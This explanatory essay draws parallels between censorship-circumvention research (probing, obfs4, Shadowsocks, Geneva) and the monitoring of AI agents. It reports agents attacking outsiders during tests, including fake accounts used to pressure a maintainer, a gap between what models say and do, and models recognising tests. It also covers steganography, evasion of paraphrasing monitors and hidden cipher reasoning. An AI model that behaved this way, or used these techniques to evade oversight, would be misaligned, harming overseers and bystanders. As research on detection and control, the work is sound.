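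A censor could narrow the suspects further by measuring how much data a silent server received before it closed the connection. A server that checks for a secret must first read a certain number of bytes. If it closes the connection as soon as the check fails, a prober can find that number by sending different amounts of random data. Shadowsocks closed after 50 bytes, Lantern's proxy after 256 and Psiphon's after 24. For most of the proxies, fewer than 0.05 percent of ordinary endpoints had the same threshold.

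Randomness did little to hide obfs4 servers. Each server picked its own threshold between 8,192 and 16,384 bytes, but all of them reset the connection immediately after 17 kilobytes of random data and waited 30 to 90 seconds before closing it after any of the smaller probes. That combination was enough to recognise them. Waiting for a random time is also conspicuous, because 82 percent of ordinary endpoints use one of ten common waiting times, such as 30 or 60 seconds, while only 0.02 percent of endpoints wait 74 seconds, for example.

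Telegram's proxy did better by never replying and never closing the connection. About 9 percent of ordinary endpoints also had no detectable threshold, which made it harder to block the proxy without blocking other servers.

The results depend on which servers the censor probes. Frolov and colleagues also probed 1.5 million endpoints found by scanning the Internet at random, and only 1.2 percent returned any data. Many were firewalls that accept every connection and then send nothing. A silent proxy would hardly stand out among these endpoints. But a censor that probes servers its citizens have just used will see endpoints more like those in the university's traffic, few of which stay silent.

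Developers changed several of the tools after the researchers told them about these flaws. Another defence is to put the proxy behind a real application, such as a web server, which Wu and colleagues call application fronting. A stranger gets an ordinary website, and only a user with the secret reaches the proxy. This avoids the problem of silence and, because the web server is real, most of the mistakes found in imitations.

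### Staged temptations for AI agents

Developers of AI agents already screen in stages. Anthropic did so in 2026 after finding that some of its Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million session records. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for a Claude model to review. The search found the four incidents already known to the company and nothing else as serious. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of sessions with internet access, much as censors miss a proxy when they don't suspect it and so never probe it.

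Both stages of that search involve only reading records. The equivalent of a probe is to give an agent a staged opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that such tests check whether a model will misbehave when it can, whereas ordinary capability tests measure what it is able to do.

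In a July 2026 AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access switched on. It tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

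In October, AISI (2026) announced the results of a follow-up study in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The investigators replayed the incident, much as the Great Firewall replays a user's packet. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the investigators took the summary from just before the attack, edited it and let the model continue. Another program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

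Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even after 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. But when the investigators stopped and asked the model about the situation, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study showed some gap between what they said and what they did. A developer that only questioned these models would have received reassuring answers.

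To see whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, each of which gave them an opportunity to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The rate was 8 percent or less for the other six. For two Claude models newer than Mythos 5, it was 0.3 percent (Mythos 5.1) and zero (Opus 5.5).

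However, the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. The investigators therefore could not say how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

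A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, or worse if it thinks only that its surroundings are fake and nobody would get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such misbehaviour as important evidence. The original incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 had described its target as simulated while attacking a real person.

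### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose an agent would misbehave in 60 percent of tempting situations that it believes are real, and never in one that it recognises as a test. If it recognises none of the developer's tests, its chance of passing ten in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If it recognises each test with a probability of 90 percent, it has only a 6 percent chance of failing each one, and its chance of passing all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or 54 percent. Ten passes are therefore strong evidence against this kind of misbehaviour if the agent can't recognise tests, but very weak evidence if it usually can.

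More tests would help if the agent recognised each one independently, since its chance of passing 100 would fall to about 0.2 percent. But tests often share flaws. If all the tests share a telltale feature, an agent with a 90 percent chance of noticing it has at least a 90 percent chance of passing them all, however many the developer adds. The Great Firewall probed from thousands of addresses, but shared timestamps linked them to a few programs. AISI's 100 scenarios varied in content, but the same software simulated them all and the same model directed events. A developer needs to vary how it builds tests as well as their scenarios.

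Recorded sessions make tests realistic because their files, errors and interruptions are genuine. Developers also have an advantage over censors, because an agent restarted from a saved point has no memory of the previous attempt, whereas a Shadowsocks server can defeat replays by remembering earlier connections. The difficulty is supplying the consequences of whatever the agent does after the restart. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay experiments because the model so often detected the simulation. Real consequences would be the most convincing, but AISI's July test came to involve a real maintainer because it had a real internet connection.

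An agent can also pass because misbehaving was too difficult. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a delivery rate of zero in AISI's scenarios. Opus 5.5's reasoning for holding back was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. A developer should therefore record why an agent declined, although the agent's own account may be unreliable.

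The developer should also compare the agent's conduct in tests with its conduct in ordinary work. Frolov and colleagues could identify servers built to reveal nothing, because ordinary servers don't behave that way. An agent that is far more careful in staged scenarios than in similar real sessions may be responding to the test. If the developer finds no such difference, a clean test result is stronger evidence of good conduct, but only for the kinds of temptation that somebody thought to stage.

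## Can a hidden message be impossible to detect?

Censors and researchers detected imitation Skype calls, random-looking proxies and silent servers because each differed measurably from ordinary traffic. Cryptographers have studied whether a disguise could leave no such difference. Simmons (1984), in *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, posed the question as a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through a warden, who reads everything and will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted, so they must hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

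Steganography, in the general sense cryptographers use, means hiding the existence of a message. The ordinary messages that a hidden message must blend in with are called the covertext.

The story reflected Simmons's work on nuclear arms control, which Anderson describes in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each country had to make sure the other's equipment wasn't adding extra information to its reports. Simmons recalled in a later paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, that a channel for authenticated messages could also carry hidden ones, and that detecting them could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. An AI developer has a similar problem with an agent that must report its results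 but shouldn't send anything else.

### Measuring the difference

In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how much ordinary and message-bearing text differ. The smaller the difference, the more false positives or misses any warden must accept. The measure is called relative entropy:

D = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x))

Here C(x) is the probability that an ordinary sender would write the text x, S(x) is the probability that a sender hiding a message would write it, and the sum runs over all possible texts. D is zero if both senders are equally likely to write every text, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) uses Cachin's definitions, under which a system is ε-secure if D is below ε and perfectly secure if D is zero.

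Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share α of ordinary texts and misses a share β of message-bearing ones. A standard result known as Pinsker's inequality gives

α + β ≥ 1 − √(ε ln 2 / 2)

If ε is 0.01 bit, the square root is about 0.06, so every detector's error rates sum to at least about 0.94, however much computing power it has. Flagging texts by coin toss gives a sum of 1, so even the best detector does only slightly better than guessing.

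For example, suppose 50 percent of ordinary emails from an office open with a greeting, 56 percent of emails with hidden messages do, and the two kinds are otherwise identical. The relative entropy is then about 0.01 bit. If the warden sees only one email, his best policy is to flag it if it has a greeting. He will accuse 50 percent of innocent senders and miss 44 percent of guilty ones, so his two error rates add up to 0.94.

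But relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so a warden who collects many emails from the same sender and counts the greetings can detect hidden messages much more reliably.

| Emails from one sender | Total relative entropy | Lowest sum of error rates under the inequality | Sum from counting greetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bit | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0 | 0.06 |

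With 1,000 emails, he can flag anyone who used at least 530 greetings. He will then wrongly accuse about 3 percent of innocent senders and miss about 3 percent of guilty ones.

The evader can respond by hiding less in each message. Relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the change to the text, so if greetings rose to only 53 percent, the relative entropy would fall to about a quarter of its previous value. If the change is proportional to r, the number of hidden bits per message, then the total relative entropy over n messages is proportional to n × r². To keep that total constant as n grows, the evader must reduce r in proportion to 1/√n, so the total hidden information, n × r, can grow only in proportion to √n. If 100 messages can safely carry 10 hidden bits, 10,000 messages can safely carry only about 100 bits.

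This is the square-root law of steganography, which *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) credits to Ker, Filler and Fridrich. Anderson similarly argues, informally, that the more covertext the warden sees, the better he can estimate its statistics and the less the prisoners can safely hide in each part of it.

The law gives an AI developer a reason to pool its records. A monitor that judges each session separately may find nothing unusual, but a small shift in a model's habits might show up across a million sessions. The developer would need a reliable record of how the model behaves when it isn't hiding anything, as the warden in the example had. The law applies only to imperfect hiding, because if the relative entropy of each message is exactly zero, the total remains zero over any number of messages.

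### What cryptographers have proved

In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* that secure steganography is possible if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. The proof covers almost any kind of communication, provided it is always unpredictable enough that no possible next block of data has a probability of one half or more, whatever came before.

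"Secure" has a weaker meaning here than in Cachin's definition of perfect security. The warden may look for any pattern, but he has only a realistic amount of computing power. With unlimited computing power, he might detect the message.

The proof also assumes that the two parties share a secret key and can sample the channel, which means generating as many independent examples of ordinary messages as they need, though they don't need a full description of its statistics. Hopper and colleagues call sampling the weakest point of their constructions. A person asked for one natural-sounding letter after another may not be able to produce independent examples, and a real warden could exploit that. In the journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, they proved that every secure system needs the ability to sample. They had also concluded that secure steganography can exist only if one-way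 functions do, but *Provably Secure Steganography Does Not Necessarily Imply One-Way Functions* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) later presented a system that is secure without that assumption.

Perfect security was harder to achieve. Earlier methods had managed it only for special kinds of covertext, such as uniformly random data. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved in 2022 that it is possible for any covertext distribution, and built an algorithm that they tested on text, speech and images from generative models. The relative entropy they measured was no larger than the computer's rounding errors, while three rival methods produced values many orders of magnitude larger. Their algorithm also generally hid more information per step.

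A warden who sees only the messages can do no better than guess against such a system. But the proof assumes that everyone knows the exact distribution of the covertext, that the two parties exchanged a key over a secure channel beforehand, and that the warden only watches.

Nobody knows the exact distribution of human writing. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues avoided this problem by using AI models to define the covertext, since a language model assigns an exact probability to every possible next word. The hiding is therefore perfect only compared with that model's ordinary output. If someone sent machine-written letters in a place where people write their own, the letters might stand out however well they matched the model. Anderson describes a contest between the prisoners' model of ordinary text and the warden's, where the danger for the prisoners is that the warden's is better.

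Evidence about the sender can also give the secret away. In *Steganography breakthrough could be a gift for hackers*, the researchers behind the 2022 algorithm said that steganography may have beaten statistical analysis of public messages, but that law enforcement has other means. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* gives the example of finding a steganography app on the user's phone.

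An AI developer is well placed to find such evidence in its agents' session records. It also has the model, so it can calculate how probable each word was. But it has no trustworthy standard of innocent reasoning to compare against. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that to collect samples of innocent reasoning, the developer would already have to know which samples hide something. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models and training methods, so samples from one model may be a poor guide to another.

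### Rewriting messages in transit

A passive warden only decides whether to let a message through. An active warden alters even messages that look innocent, in case they contain something hidden. Anderson describes how American postal censors did this during the Second World War by deleting the X's that lovers used for kisses, moving the hands of watches and replacing loose stamps. They also reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased, suggesting that the original wording had carried a hidden message.

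Hopper and colleagues note that a warden who could replace every message with a new one of the same kind would destroy all hidden content, but he would also destroy the open content. If a censor replaced every business letter with a different but equally plausible one, nobody could do business by post. An active warden's power therefore depends on how much he can change without making the messages useless to honest people.

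According to Anderson, a warden can block a hidden channel completely if he understands the ordinary messages at least as well as the prisoners do and if the hidden information separates cleanly from the rest. He can then replace the hidden part with noise. Often the two don't separate cleanly. A picture may absorb some noise without visible damage, but the warden doesn't know which parts matter to the prisoners, so adding noise reduces how much hidden information gets through without stopping it entirely.

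Hopper and colleagues also proved that a hidden message can survive rewriting if the two parties know a limit on what the warden will change, such as 1 percent of the bits. But their most general construction looked impractical to them.

The equivalent for AI agents would be a second model that paraphrases each message before another agent reads it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that no known scheme offers principled guarantees against a monitor that deliberately tampers with messages, although some can withstand simple noise. The 2002 proof is consistent with this because it covers only tampering within a known limit.

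But a paraphraser has to preserve a message's meaning, so it can't remove information that the meaning carries. Schroeder de Witt also cites research that found that even simple paraphrasing set-ups significantly reduced usefulness. The loss could be especially large for software agents, because changing the exact wording of a command or file name might break their work.

### Disrupting the first agreement

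The 2002 and 2022 results both assume that the two parties already share a secret. Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* showed that people who have never met or exchanged a secret can still communicate without detection, but only if the warden's computing power is limited.

An active warden can disrupt the parties' first exchange without detecting it. Li and Craver showed that when the parties share no key, the number of errors needed to disrupt a hidden message grows no faster than the square root of the covertext's length. If 100 errors are enough in a text of 10,000 characters, about 1,000 are enough in a text of a million, so the share of the text that the warden has to change falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

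Spreading the message over more text therefore makes it more fragile. This is true even if the warden can add errors only at random. Li and Craver conclude that the warden can postpone the first handshake indefinitely with a vanishingly small error rate. Schroeder de Witt is less confident about active monitoring in general and thinks evaders could overcome some of its effects by trying again.

The limit no longer applies once the two sides share a key, so the watcher has to act before then, as China's censor did when it collected the addresses of Tor's bridges. A developer could likewise restrict free-form messages between agents that haven't worked together before. The developer would have less control over what the agents already share, such as conventions that copies of one model learned in training.

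A developer might also pose as another agent to see whether its own agents respond when contacted secretly. Schroeder de Witt warns that this test would fail if the agents could authenticate one another. The Great Firewall's probes had the same problem with obfs4.

### When a small leak does great harm

If a watcher can't close a hidden channel, it can try to limit how much information the channel carries. The computer scientist Butler Lampson gave this advice in a 1973 note on what he called the confinement problem. In his example, as Schroeder de Witt recounts it, a customer gives confidential data to a service program, which does some work and prepares a bill. The program's owner may see the bill but not the data. However, the program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. The bill would then be a covert channel, which is an information route that the system's designer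 did not intend.

The customer could solve this by preparing the bill for the owner to accept or reject. For covert channels the watcher can't remove, Lampson suggested reducing their capacity as far as possible without making the system useless.

If the customer would accept any of 16 amounts as plausible, each bill can carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and twelve monthly bills at most 48 bits. A developer could set a similar limit by making an agent choose from a fixed list of answers. An agent that can only approve or reject each change to a program can convey at most one bit per change through its answers.

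Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting information doesn't necessarily limit harm when the sender and receiver are strategic, meaning they can reason about what is worth sending and how the other will interpret it. A strategic agent can pick out the most damaging fact in a customer's record, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, while an ordinary program has no reason to choose that fact. If the receiver can work out which fact the sender would choose, the channel has to carry only the answer, which may take just one bit.

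This is the strategic confinement problem. According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the average amount of information needed to convey it.

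The condition on capacity can be very hard to meet. Suppose 1 in 100 patients has an illness that an employer might hold against them. Because so few patients have it, conveying who does takes only about 0.08 bit per patient on average, which is the entropy of a patient's status. A hospital's agent with a covert channel of 0.1 bit per patient could therefore reveal every patient's status. At 0.04 bit, it could still report on half the patients, so the developer would have to reduce the capacity to a small fraction of the entropy to make the harm small.

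Limiting capacity works much better against harms that require many bits. To steal a large AI model, someone has to copy its parameters, which might take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them through a covert channel that carried a million bits a day would take about 22,000 years. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity reduction is often enough against such harms.

A one-bit signal also does no harm unless the receiver can act on it. For example, an agent waiting for a signal to attack needs access to its target, and a developer can deny that access without detecting the signal. This supports Schroeder de Witt's conclusion that designers should limit the harm agents can do even if they can't guarantee confinement.

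The condition about shared knowledge is harder to test. Schroeder de Witt presents no new experiments but cites studies in which language models reliably made the same choices in coordination games. Preliminary work suggests that independent agents coordinate better when they have shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge. These findings make the argument plausible, but they don't show that agents would independently choose the same damaging fact in a confidential record.

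One objection is that more capable AI would also help the monitor. Schroeder de Witt replies that monitors would mainly get better at detecting hidden messages and limiting how much they can carry, while agents would get better at turning the remaining capacity into results. That may be true of monitors that examine messages, but a monitor can also examine the results.

### Judging a message by its effects

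The prisoners hide messages in their letters to plan their escape. A warden who can't find these messages may still be able to tell that the letters help the prisoners. Anwar and colleagues use this idea to detect hidden information without recognising or decoding it.

The method compares a receiver, which may know how to read the hidden content, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know how. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. The watcher measures how much the message improves each model's best achievable score. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's.

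| | Accuracy without the message | Accuracy with the message | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

Here the gap is 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. Dividing it by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap of 0.83, so the sentinel couldn't use about five-sixths of the information that helped the receiver. A message in plain language should help two equally able models by about the same amount, so its gap should be close to zero. The method doesn't depend on how the message looks, so it can work even when the hiding is perfect by Cachin's measure.

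The sender and receiver can also be the same model. In that case, the message is the model's own written reasoning, which might help the model more than it helps anyone else who reads it.

By mid-2026, evaluations had found that models could use simple schemes to hide limited amounts of information, and there were early signs that agents with tools could do more. Because these abilities were still "nascent", Anwar and colleagues simulated hidden reasoning in their experiments.

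In the first, a model wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, harder multiple-choice questions and a coin-tracking task. The researchers scrambled a varying share of the words in the sentinel's copy but not the receiver's. With an equally able sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with every word scrambled. With a weaker sentinel and little scrambling, the gap was negative, because the reasoning helped the weaker model more than it helped the receiver.

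They also trained models to reason with private codewords on the coin task. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel shared none of the receiver's codewords, 0.29 when it shared half of them, and about zero when the two models were identical.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher while inserting a backdoor into a program. A backdoor is a hidden function that a secret input activates. The sentinels tried to recover that input from the model's reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may be better at reading one another's ciphers, or GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have limited its performance.

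The size of the gap also depends on the task. In another test, the researchers scrambled words but not numbers. There was almost no gap when the models used the reasoning to predict the answer to a problem, but there was a large one when they had to find remarks showing that the writer knew it was being evaluated. A watcher who tested only the first task would have concluded that nothing was hidden in the reasoning.

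The gap shrank when the sentinel had more time to reason, because it worked out the codewords more often. A paraphraser trained to reduce the gap almost eliminated it while preserving the information the receiver needed.

But a gap of zero doesn't prove good conduct. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The model used its summaries to predict decisions in biased data, where English applicants always failed and Welsh applicants always succeeded. The sentinel could interpret the tone at least as well as the receiver, so there was no positive gap. The summaries passed on the bias, but they contained nothing hidden by Anwar and colleagues' definition.

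The method works only if the watcher can intercept a message, replay it to both models and evaluate their responses without irreversible real-world effects. The watcher also needs a task with known answers. Anwar and colleagues estimated each model's best achievable score by prompting it, which may not bring out its full ability. Underestimating the sentinel's ability would suggest hidden information where there is none, while underestimating the receiver's could cause the watcher to miss information that is hidden.

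A receiver might deliberately do badly to reduce the gap. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult, because the receiver would have to match the sentinel's performance without knowing which sentinel the watcher was using. A gap can also appear because the sentinel isn't capable enough to follow sound reasoning. If the gap persists with several very capable sentinels, hidden information is a more likely explanation.

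Rare hidden messages would also be hard to find this way. The gap combines four accuracy scores, so if the watcher measures each with n independent trials, the standard error of the gap is at most about 1/√n. After 64 trials per score, a gap of 25 points is at least two standard errors from zero. But if only 1 message in 100 contained hidden information, the average gap would fall to 0.25 point, and the watcher might need as many as 640,000 trials per score to detect it. The method is therefore better suited to messages already under suspicion. Anwar and colleagues suggest using statistical tests that need fewer resources for initial screening.

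According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading AI lab to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning as of April 2026. Anthropic paraphrases a model's reasoning, trains the original base model separately on the paraphrased and unparaphrased versions, and compares the results. If the version trained on unparaphrased reasoning does better, the paraphrasing may have removed hidden content, or it may have removed legitimate steps, which would cause a false alarm. The test could also miss hidden content if the paraphrasing left it in place or if the base model couldn't learn the code from the available examples.

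Schroeder de Witt questions whether a watcher would see the effects of hidden communication in time to prevent harm. A test that ends today won't reveal a signal that an agent plans to act on next month. Even when the effects are immediate, the watcher needs time to replay the message and compare the results. A developer could delay irreversible actions until the test finished, but that would slow honest agents too.

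## How fast does each side adapt?

A censor's test or a circumvention tool works only until the other side adapts. Researchers have measured how long each side took to adapt in China, where the delays seem to have depended on staff routines and politics as well as technical ability.

### How long a published address survives

Tor Browser, the program most people use to reach Tor, comes with a few built-in bridges. Their addresses are in its public source code, so a censor can find them without analysing any traffic. *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies* (Fifield and Tsai, 2016) measured how long censors took to block new ones.

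From December 2015 to June 2016, researchers' computers in China, Iran and the United States tried to connect to Tor bridges every 20 minutes. Tor's developers made each new bridge address public in stages. They proposed it on a public bug tracker, added it to the source code, usually circulated a test version of the browser, and then released the new version. All the new bridges used obfs4, which resists probing, so the censor most likely learned the addresses from Tor's publications.

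The bridges came out in five batches, and the Great Firewall blocked them 7, 2, 18, 11 and 36 days after release. When a batch contained several bridges, the firewall blocked them all within the same 20 minutes. The blocking always happened on a weekday, between about 10:40 and 17:20 Chinese time. Fifield and Tsai suggest that a person found the addresses after an unpredictable delay and that an automatic process then blocked them.

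By then the same firewall often probed suspected secret bridges within a second. Its automated decisions were fast, but it was slow when someone apparently had to look something up.

Four bridges that only Tor's Android app used stayed reachable in China throughout the study, although they ran on the same machines as bridges that the firewall blocked. In Iran, Fifield and Tsai detected no blocking of the built-in bridges. In Kazakhstan, Fifield later measured a blocking delay of 43 or 71 days, depending on which of two releases he counted from.

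Fifield and Tsai point out that if a censor needs n days to block a new bridge, developers could introduce another every n − 1 days. If the five Chinese delays had stayed the same, introducing new bridges every 30 days would have given users a working one about 45 percent of the time. Introducing them every 7 days would have raised that to 86 percent. It was unclear how soon the censor would notice the new schedule and speed up.

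The censor sped up in October 2016, though not in response to a new release schedule. Fifield found that the firewall had begun blocking bridges before their release, in one case 27 days before. To learn how the censor was getting the addresses, Tor's developers had listed one bridge in the source code behind a marker that tells the browser to ignore the line. The firewall did not block that bridge until four days after the developers removed the marker. Fifield concluded that the censor had previously run finished copies of the browser to see where they connected, and was now extracting addresses from the source code. More frequent releases would then have helped only if the developers also shortened the time between adding an address to the code and releasing it.

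*Detecting Censor Detection* (2017) accepts that such tricks only prolong the cat-and-mouse game. It still argues that they are worthwhile as long as censors remain slow, because a small effort restores access for many people and reveals how the censor works.

### One full cycle

Shadowsocks provides a complete example of move and reply, which Wu and colleagues documented while taking part in it.

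| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Users in China can connect reliably after developers fix the flaws that probes exploited |
| 6 November 2021 | The firewall starts to block fully encrypted traffic by passive detection |
| 16 November 2021 | Researchers publish details of the new blocking |
| 13 January 2022 | They share a workaround with a group of developers |
| 14 January 2022 | Three tools include it |
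| October 2022 | A second workaround comes out |
| February 2023 | Both workarounds reportedly still work |
| 15 March 2023 | The blocking stops |

The censor took about 14 months to respond to the 2020 defences. The first workaround for its new detector took 68 days, and most of that time presumably went into finding out how the detector worked. Developers needed only a day to use that information once they had it.

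The first workaround changed the opening bytes of a connection so that it met one of the detector's exemptions. This required a small change to the user's program and none to the server. Wu and colleagues called it a stopgap, because the censor could defeat it by ignoring the first few bytes and testing the rest. The second workaround was harder to defeat. It added ones or zeros to a packet until the proportion of ones no longer looked like that of encrypted data, then shuffled the bits in an order that both ends could work out from their shared password. This made a packet at most about 18 percent longer, so a tool could do it to every packet.

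The stopgap was still working 13 months later. The censor may have been content with catching people who hadn't updated their software, or it may have moved its staff to something else. In October 2022 it began a separate campaign against tools that hide their traffic inside TLS.

The dates in Wu and colleagues' presentation of the study also suggest that politics influenced the timing. The blocking began two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee and stopped two days after Xi Jinping was re-elected president. The campaign against TLS-based tools started 11 days before the party congress that gave Xi another term as leader. China has many important political dates, and nobody tested whether these matches were closer than chance would produce, but they fit the earlier evidence that people decide when to act on what the firewall has detected.

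### Evolving a way past the censor

The 68 days in 2021 and 2022 went on human detective work. For another kind of evasion, software can do the detective work itself.

A censor's on-path device must track a forbidden connection to close it with forged packets, and it usually follows a simplified version of the Internet's rules. It can therefore misread a packet that the destination reads correctly. If the user's computer alters its packets in the right way, the device may lose track of the connection or treat it as already closed.

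*Geneva* (Bock, Hughey and colleagues, 2019) automates the search for such alterations with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. Its four basic actions are dropping a packet, duplicating it, splitting it and changing a field in its header. A strategy combines these actions and specifies which packets they apply to. Geneva runs each strategy against the real censor, scores the results, keeps some of the best and creates new strategies by changing and combining them. It only has to detect whether the connection got through, and needs no information about the censor's equipment.

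In the laboratory, Geneva rediscovered 30 of 36 strategies from earlier research. The other six needed actions it didn't have, such as waiting between packets. It also revived methods that had stopped working by evolving them into new variants. According to Lantern's summary, 23 of 27 live sessions against the Great Firewall produced a working strategy, and each session took 4 to 8 hours.

The results were specific to each censor. According to Lantern, one group of strategies succeeded 80 to 96 percent of the time in China and never in Kazakhstan. Another worked every time on an Indian network but only 3 percent of the time in China. The search transferred much better than the strategies. *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (2023) describes running Geneva against Turkmenistan's censor from March 2022. Geneva found five new strategies, all of which worked every time.

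A censor can respond by looking for signs of packet tampering. *One-Prompt Censorship Evasion via Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) tested three simulated censors against a Geneva strategy that had been widely successful in China. The strategy beat two of them, but the third recognised its duplicated and malformed packets.

The search is even easier to detect than the finished strategy because it involves many failed attempts. In *DeResistor*, Amich, Eshete and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that identified individual Geneva connections with about 99 percent accuracy. By combining evidence from a user's successive connections, they could usually identify a Geneva user after two connections.

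To see why two flags can be enough, suppose a classifier flags 99 percent of search connections and 1 percent of ordinary ones, and that 1 user in 1,000 is running a search. One flag raises the probability that a user is searching from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. If the classifier's errors are independent, a second flag raises it to 91 percent, and an unflagged connection after that would lower it back to 9 percent.

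Amich and colleagues' tool, DeResistor, takes advantage of this by pausing the search and mixing in ordinary browsing. It also favours strategies that look less unusual. The strategies it found worked up to 98 percent of the time in China and every time in India and Kazakhstan. But a censor that did detect a search could do more than block the user. It could report the user to the police, or return misleading results so that the search settled on a strategy that didn't work.

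### Learning to look ordinary

Geneva learns from a censor's reactions. Two systems from 2026 learn from ordinary traffic instead, so they can prepare for methods that a censor hasn't yet used. Both are designed to hide the packet sizes and timing that can reveal a proxy inside an encrypted connection.

Most tools hide such patterns by adding padding or delay. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *obfsgen* why this often fails. Proxy traffic stands out because some of its bursts are too large and its replies too slow, and padding and delay can only make them larger and slower. Their system instead sends data on a schedule generated by a model trained on about 23 million connections at a university. The model predicts the size and timing of each piece of data from everything before it. Data waits for the next scheduled transmission, and the program adds padding if there isn't enough data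 to fill it.

In *CenShaper*, Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi (2026) make each proxy imitate a different real server. They studied about 12 million connections at an American Internet provider and found that servers differ considerably. For most busy servers, 160 recorded connections were enough to capture the pattern. CenShaper's model then generates sizes and timings for the first 20 packets of each connection. Learning to recognise one proxy should therefore do little to help a censor recognise the next.

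| System | What the censor has | How well the censor does |
|---|---|---|
| obfsgen | Examples of known proxy traffic | Little better than guessing |
| obfsgen | Ordinary traffic, from which it flags any deviation | Has some difficulty |
| obfsgen | A copy of the trained model | Distinguishes the traffic moderately well |
| CenShaper | The existing test for nested handshakes | Detects about 3%, down from over 85% |
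| CenShaper | Examples from proxies that imitate other servers | Detects 8.2% |
| CenShaper | Examples of every imitation in use | Detects 77% |

The CenShaper figures assume a false positive rate of 1 percent. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 connections lead to proxies. Before CenShaper, the nested-handshake test would have caught about 85 of them and wrongly flagged 99 other connections. Against CenShaper, it would catch 3 and still wrongly flag 99, which makes it almost useless for blocking.

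Neither system has a track record against a live censor yet. Hussain and colleagues also leave out active probing and anything a censor might notice after the first 20 packets. The jump from 8 to 77 percent shows how much the result depends on the censor's access to examples, and a censor can get some by signing up as a user.

### Spies among the users

Makers of circumvention tools have to give proxy addresses to strangers, some of whom work for the censor. *Enemy At the Gateways* (Nasr, Farhang and colleagues, 2017) models this as a game between the proxy distributor and the censor.

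The distributor scores each user. Users gain points by using a proxy for a long time and lose points when the censor blocks proxies they knew about. High scorers get priority for new proxies, and users whose scores fall too low get none. The censor therefore has a reason to wait, because blocking a proxy cuts off its users but also lowers the scores of any of its own agents who knew the address.

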